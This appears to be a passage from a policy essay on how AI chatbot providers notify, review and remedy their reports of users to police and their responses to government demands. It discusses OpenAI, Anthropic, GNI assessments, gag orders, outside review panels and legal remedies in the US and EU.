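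Cheon and colleagues found that five of the six companies they studied state a principle of notifying users of government demands. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses anything. If a gag order prevents this, it tells them after the order expires. It may also tell them when the police ask it to preserve their data, which gives users more time to prepare. When an emergency delays notice, Google and Meta promise to notify users once the reason for the delay has ended.

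OpenAI's policy doesn't set a minimum time between notice and disclosure. Meta gave the Pennsylvania users ten days, which is very little for someone who has never hired a lawyer. Three weeks would be better. For civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) promises notice only "where legally possible and appropriate". A politician who wants to unmask a critic can sue for defamation instead of sending the police, so users need the same firm promise of notice in civil cases.

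Gag orders can also last indefinitely. Of the gag orders Microsoft had received, 68% had no end date. After Microsoft sued, the Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2017 to limit most such orders to a year. A provider should keep a list of every gag order with its expiry date and challenge any that has none, because users who were promised delayed notice may never receive it if nobody checks whether the order has ended.

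### Telling users about the provider's own reports

Cheon and colleagues found no company that promises to tell users after reporting them to the police on its own initiative. This is partly because no law they examined requires it, and because warning someone who is about to attack could defeat the purpose of the report. Companies probably also want to avoid complaints and lawsuits, and to avoid revealing mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

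People the police looked up and decided were harmless need notice most. Someone who is arrested soon finds out, as the Florida woman did, but these people may have a file for years without knowing it, and may wonder why border officers keep stopping them.

American patients have a stronger right. Under federal health privacy rules, they can ask a doctor or hospital for a list of disclosures, which Cheon and colleagues note includes reports made to avert a threat. In the EU, people can ask a company who has received their data, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the company must normally name the recipients. But the EU's definition of a recipient excludes authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry under EU or member-state law. A provider could argue that this exception covers the French police, but it would have a harder time arguing that it covers the FBI.

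Cheon and colleagues propose that companies inform the user once the risk has ended. The company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or break a legal duty of confidentiality, but would have to record its reasons. A fixed timetable would make this work. For example, after reporting the user in Canada who threatened to stab his former manager, the provider would set a review date 90 days later and then ask the police whether the case is open and whether notice would endanger anyone. If the police objected, they would give a reason and the provider would wait another 90 days. After a year, the provider would send the notice unless a senior employee outside the referral team agreed in writing to a further delay. If the police never reply, the provider should decide for itself.

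The wording of the notice can protect the person threatened. The man may assume that his former manager reported him, so the notice should explain that the provider's own software flagged the conversation and that nobody he knows was involved. It should not mention whether anyone warned the manager. If he threatened a partner or family member, the provider should ask the police to speak to that person before it notifies him, because he may open the message at home. If that person is still at risk, the provider should withhold the notice.

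The notice should include the date, the recipient, the grounds for the disclosure and a copy of what the provider sent. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer had to argue about whether OpenAI had left out ChatGPT's replies, and a copy would have settled the question. At about 200 referrals a quarter, one or two employees could handle all of this.

Some users will be horrified to learn that a company reported them over a crime novel, and they may stop confiding in chatbots. That is a real drawback of notice, but secrecy has a similar one. Cheon and colleagues cite a study which found that, after Edward Snowden's revelations, people searched less for terms they thought might interest the government. Those people had received no notice and were guessing. If users know that a company tells people when it reports them, they can at least take silence as a good sign.

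### Users whom a foreign state pursues

A provider has no reason to delay notice when the danger to the user comes from the state. If a government tries to obtain an exile's conversations through a legal demand, a forged request or a planted employee, the provider should tell the exile immediately.

In December 2015, Twitter confronted the engineer Ali Alzabarah over accounts he had looked up for Saudi Arabia. It then told a few dozen users that state-sponsored actors might have targeted their accounts, though he had allegedly opened thousands. The notices did not mention an employee, so the recipients could not know that a stronger password would not have helped. A useful warning would include what was taken, how it was taken and, if the company is reasonably sure, which government was responsible. A Saudi dissident who learns that an official has their phone number can change it and warn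 their relatives.

Providers should also tell users about demands they refuse. OpenAI's policy promises notice "before disclosing", so it is unclear whether users hear about a demand that leads to no disclosure. The exile in Germany would want to know that his old government had asked for his conversations, even if it got nothing, because it might ask his email provider next.

The policy's exception for notice "prohibited by law" is risky because it doesn't specify whose law. If it covers any country's law, a dictatorship could stop the provider from notifying users by attaching a gag order to every demand. The exception should cover only laws that bind the company holding the data. A provider with staff in the country that sent the demand should move them out before notifying the user, because the police there may treat the notice as a crime.

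Warning users can bring political pressure on a company. In October 2023 Apple told several Indian opposition politicians and journalists that state-sponsored attackers might be targeting their iPhones. The *Washington Post* later reported that Indian officials had pressed Apple's representatives there to help soften the political impact of the warnings. Employees abroad should therefore decide whether to warn someone, and they can send the message before anyone in the local office knows about it.

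The warning can endanger a user who still lives under the government in question. Police who search a phone and find a message about a state investigation will want to know why the owner kept it. The provider should show the full text only after the user logs in, use a neutral subject line in any email, and let the user permanently delete the message. It should not suggest leaving the country or destroying files, since that advice could lead to a separate charge. It can give the contact details of a digital-security helpline such as Access Now's, whose staff can ask about the user's situation before advising them.

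## Outside assessment, appeal and remedy

Someone who learns that a company reported him to the police over a crime novel will struggle to find an outsider to review the decision. Each provider writes its own criteria for referrals, applies them and decides which figures to release. The closest thing the industry has to an outside check is the Global Network Initiative's assessment of its members, which concentrates on government demands.

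### What GNI's assessors check

A company that belongs to GNI hires and pays a GNI-accredited assessor. The assessor reads internal policies, interviews staff and reviews past cases, such as an order for a user's data that the company narrowed or refused. The company helps choose the cases, and GNI's other members can suggest topics. The assessor reports in confidence to GNI's board, which includes companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. The board votes on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. The public gets a summary that usually doesn't name the company involved in each case.

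The board approved all three companies in the first round, published in 2014, all five in the second, and all 11 in the third, published in April 2020. This may be because only fairly conscientious companies join, but good faith is also a lenient standard, and a board on which companies have so many seats may be reluctant to fail one.

Telenor was one of the 11. Ten months after GNI published that result, the army seized power in Myanmar, and Telenor was soon handing over its customers' call logs. The assessment may have been right about Telenor's procedures for handling demands, but it didn't measure how much the company would have to hand over if those procedures stopped working. Assessors could measure this by asking each member what the state could take from each of its local offices after a coup.

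Secrecy limits the assessments too. Companies can withhold legally privileged documents, and gag orders stop them from showing assessors secret demands. EFF, an early GNI member, resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures. It was no longer comfortable taking part without knowing what compromises the government was forcing on member companies. GNI regretted the decision and kept pressing governments to let companies reveal more. It also acknowledged that assessors could not examine how companies had handled American national security orders.

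EFF was right about those orders, because assessors cannot vouch for decisions they are not allowed to see. Assessors can still read ordinary demands, some of which are political. Google and Meta, both GNI members, complied with some of the subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security used to identify critics of immigration enforcement. Those subpoenas would be good cases to examine in the companies' next assessments.

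Microsoft, which also runs a chatbot, is another long-standing member. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have joined by 2025. Joining would bring some scrutiny of how they answer government demands but would do less about proactive referrals, because GNI wrote its principles to address pressure from governments.

The Global Network Initiative's work on AI has the same limit. In its October 2025 brief, it noted that police in the United States and Britain had begun to demand chatbot logs and that it expected other countries to follow. A summary for companies, *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025), advises them to challenge or limit demands that fail the human-rights test and to open accessible channels for complaints. It also recommends involving AI safety staff when companies assess demands. These staff can explain what a chat log reveals, but someone else should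 make the decision because their job is to find dangerous users. The Global Network Initiative asks governments for independent oversight of surveillance, remedies for misuse and safeguards on requests for user data. The brief sorts government actions toward AI companies into five types, including informal pressure, but none of them covers a report that a company volunteers unless an official prompted it.

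### When the company is the target

A provider's decision to report a user most needs outside review when the provider is the one threatened. Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises the *San Francisco Standard*'s review of police records. In five cases the user had made the threat to Claude or in a customer support chat. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

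In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human, wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and judged the threat credible. The man later told the *Standard* that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". On 29 July another user told Claude that they would take explosives to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, after the supposed attack time had passed and when the offices were closed for the week. The analyst who spoke to the police did not consider the threat credible.

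In the most troubling case, in August, a user wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). Anthropic told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. But it refused to show them the messages, citing an internal policy, Boguslaw reported in the *American Prospect*. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September. A company spokesperson told the *Standard* that this was "our safeguards process working as intended".

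Anthropic had good reasons to call the police. Days after the August messages, according to the *Standard*, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Any firm would call the police about a bomb threat sent by post, and a message to customer support is much like a letter. But the firm would normally give the police the letter. In August they received a name and an alarming summary, without the words they needed to judge whether the sender was joking. Sending less information is meant to protect the user, but in this case it left him worse off.

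Anthropic also seems to apply a looser test to threats against itself than to requests from the police. It says it answers an emergency request only where disclosure is necessary to prevent danger of death or serious injury, and it would be hard to describe the July report that way. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, Anthropic may not have to meet that test, because a separate exception lets a provider disclose data to protect its own rights or property. A provider would therefore have more legal freedom to report a threat to its own office than a threat to someone else's. Anthropic's privacy policy has also allowed it since 8 July to share consumers' conversations with police on a "good faith belief", though the policy does not apply to business accounts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026).

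These reports can reach police in other countries. On 24 November a man near Seoul, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight, Kim (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers went to his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by. They found nothing dangerous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). A real bomber could have sent the explosives in those eight days. The delay suggests that someone who handled the message did not treat it as an emergency, and a phone call or a less dramatic visit might have been enough.

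Boguslaw argues that Anthropic is building a system to monitor people who oppose AI. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". An advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's questions. In his main example of monitoring in practice, security staff learned an hour ahead that a protest had moved and took an executive out through a service entrance. This is less alarming than his conclusion, since many large companies would do the same.

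The list of people is more worrying than the protest alert, because a government could demand it. Officials who considered AI vital to national security might want to know who campaigns against it, and a company's file of persons of interest would make those people easier to identify. Anthropic should limit the list to people who have threatened violence, delete entries after a fixed period and keep protest organisers off it.

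Companies also have a financial motive to report too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that AI firms face significant liability if they keep quiet and a crime follows. He added that as the public comes to dislike them more, they will feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets. In one lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

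A provider can't leave its own security to outsiders, but it can use the same threshold for threats against its staff as for threats against anyone else. An employee who does not report to the security department should apply that threshold. The police should receive the threatening passage as well as the user's name, and an outside reviewer should check every such report afterwards. At the rate in the San Francisco records, the reviewer would read about one conversation every two months, plus any that Anthropic reported elsewhere.

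### Who could review a referral

Several kinds of reviewer could check a provider's decisions, and a government would have to approach each differently to control it.

| Reviewer | Timing | What it could stop | How a government could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights officer with a veto | Before disclosure | A report or response that exposes someone to persecution | Press the company to replace the officer |
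| Two employees from separate teams | Before disclosure | An impostor, a planted employee or a hasty misreading | Threaten the chief executive, who can overrule both |
| Standing outside panel | Weeks afterwards | A drift towards reporting too much, or bias in the company's own cases | Influence appointments, or silence members with gag orders |
| Regulator | Months afterwards | A company that ignores its published rules | Replace its head, then use its powers to demand more reports |
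| Judge | Days after an emergency disclosure | Police keeping data they obtained with a false story | Control the courts |

Of these, only a human-rights officer would have the whole job of asking what the recipient will do with the information. But the post is easy to abolish. Twitter laid off its human-rights team about a week after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. European law offers a partial model by barring companies from dismissing their data protection officers for doing their job. A provider could go further and require a public board vote to remove its human-rights officer.

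The veto adds another point where a warning about a massacre can be held up. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, lawyers allege that one team overruled another that wanted to call the police. The officer's veto should therefore cover only countries where police are likely to misuse a report, and the officer should have to give written reasons. In Canada, two employees from separate teams are enough, as long as neither works for the team that handles relations with governments.

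Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that began work in 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta funds it through a trust so that it can't simply cut off the money. A similar panel for police referrals could read every one. At an hour each, a quarter's worth of OpenAI's referrals would take one person about five weeks. The panel should also read a sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed. If it saw only referrals, it could find only reports that should not have gone out, and its criticism would push the company to report less. The provider would probably have to remove names before sharing anything with the panel, because the Stored Communications Act may bar it from showing users' messages to outsiders.

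Unlike a panel, a regulator can compel a company to produce documents and fine it if it refuses. But regulators are part of the state they may need to resist. At the start of 2012 Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, whose term had more than two years left. The EU's highest court ruled that this broke European law, but only in April 2014, when the term was nearly over. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in American counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without enough members to open new inquiries. If a regulator receives details of every referral, as Canada's Bill C-34 proposes, a later government can collect them from the regulator as well as from the company. The regulator should therefore see cases without names unless it is investigating a complaint.

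Judges can review emergency requests afterward, without slowing the response. Under California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015, a state or local agency that obtains electronic information in an emergency must ask a court for approval within three court days. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, the agency must destroy the data and notify the person concerned. Such a rule would have made it much harder for the FBI to send its false emergency letters to phone companies, but the California law does not bind the bureau.

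When a company volunteers communications, the same law generally requires police to destroy them within 90 days unless someone in the conversation consents or a court lets them keep the material. This rule does not cover basic subscriber details such as a name, email address or phone number. In the August case Anthropic withheld the messages and handed over the man's details, so the police could apparently keep them without asking a judge. Legislators should extend the 90-day rule to the identity of anyone a provider reports, because in a political case the name is the most dangerous information to disclose.

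### What a wrongly reported person can do now

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set the usual standard for correcting such mistakes. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it, whether through an apology, compensation or steps to prevent a repeat. Its complaints process should be accessible, predictable and fair, and people should be able to get the information they need to use it. The commentary to the Principles adds that a company can't legitimately decide the outcome of a complaint against itself alone. The Principles are not binding, but GNI's brief recommends them to AI companies as the model for handling complaints.

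Providers fall well short of this. Anthropic lets people appeal against bans. It received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned some 1,700 bans, a success rate of about 3%. Far more appeals succeeded in the next six months. Its reviewers clearly make mistakes that they discover only when somebody objects. Anthropic's published figures include no appeals against reports to the police, though a mistaken report can do far more damage than a mistaken ban.

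The law helps a little, and more in Europe than in the United States.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| See the record | Request files from federal agencies; Californians can also ask many companies for their data | Request a copy from the provider, with exceptions |
| Correct it | The provider has no general duty to send the police a correction | The provider must normally pass corrections to recipients |
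| Complain | To the company or a state attorney general | To a data protection authority, free of charge |
| Claim damages | Sue under the Stored Communications Act, if it applies | Sue for financial loss or distress |

All of these steps depend on knowing about the report, and no company Cheon and colleagues studied promises to reveal one. Even a person who knows will find it hard to see and correct the record. The federal Privacy Act gives correction rights mainly to American citizens and permanent residents, and the FBI has exempted its main files from much of it. Anyone in the world can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the bureau can withhold a lot. The man near Seoul might learn that the FBI has a file on him only when he applies for an American visa.

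In Europe a provider that corrects a user's data must usually tell everyone who received it. Here too the provider could argue that police who obtained data for a particular inquiry do not count as recipients. It's also unclear what the provider would correct. The man did write that he would blow up the building, so the record of his message is accurate. The error was in suggesting that he might mean it, and a company can call that suggestion an opinion.

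Damages are even harder to get. The Stored Communications Act lets a customer sue a provider that knowingly breaks it, and sets a minimum award of $1,000 for those who win. But a provider has a complete defence if it decided in good faith that the emergency exception allowed the disclosure. That defence is sensible for an employee who has to act within minutes, but it leaves an innocent user to bear the losses from an honest mistake, which may include legal fees, a broken door or a lost job. A user suing for defamation in California would generally have to show that the company knew its report was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

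People can also complain to the bodies that apply the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. SOMO's complaint against Telenor took more than four years and ended in a non-binding statement.

### Putting a mistaken report right

A provider could offer a much better remedy without waiting for a new law. The notice telling a user about a report should explain how to contest it. An employee who had no part in the report would review the conversation, along with anything the user wants to add, and answer within a month. If the user disagreed with the answer, the outside panel would decide, as the UN Principles require.

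If the panel or the employee found a mistake, the provider would write to every authority it had informed. The letter would identify the report, explain why it was wrong, and ask the recipient to delete it and forward the correction to anyone else who had received it. In the Korean case, the provider would write to the FBI and, through it, to the police in Namyangju. Police may ignore the request, but the user would have a copy of the letter to show a border officer or an employer. The provider would also restore the account and pay reasonable legal costs, up to a published limit, without requiring proof that anyone acted in bad faith. With a few hundred referrals a quarter, even generous payments would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

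A reported user might appeal to find out how detection works, or to harass a victim he thinks informed on him. The panel can withhold details about detection and informants as long as it tells the user it has done so. People who were planning an attack will also appeal, and most of them will lose.

Assessments and appeals would not free a political prisoner, but when a disclosure has led to someone being detained by a hostile state, the company can pay for lawyers, support the family and help relatives to leave. Yahoo tried something similar in 2007. When it settled with the families of Shi Tao and another Chinese prisoner, it also put about $17 million into a fund for other dissidents, which the campaigner Harry Wu administered. Ten years later a group of former prisoners sued, alleging that only about $700,000, or 4%, had gone to help people in their position. A company that sets up such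 a fund should choose an administrator who must publish accounts, and give former prisoners seats on the body that approves the spending.
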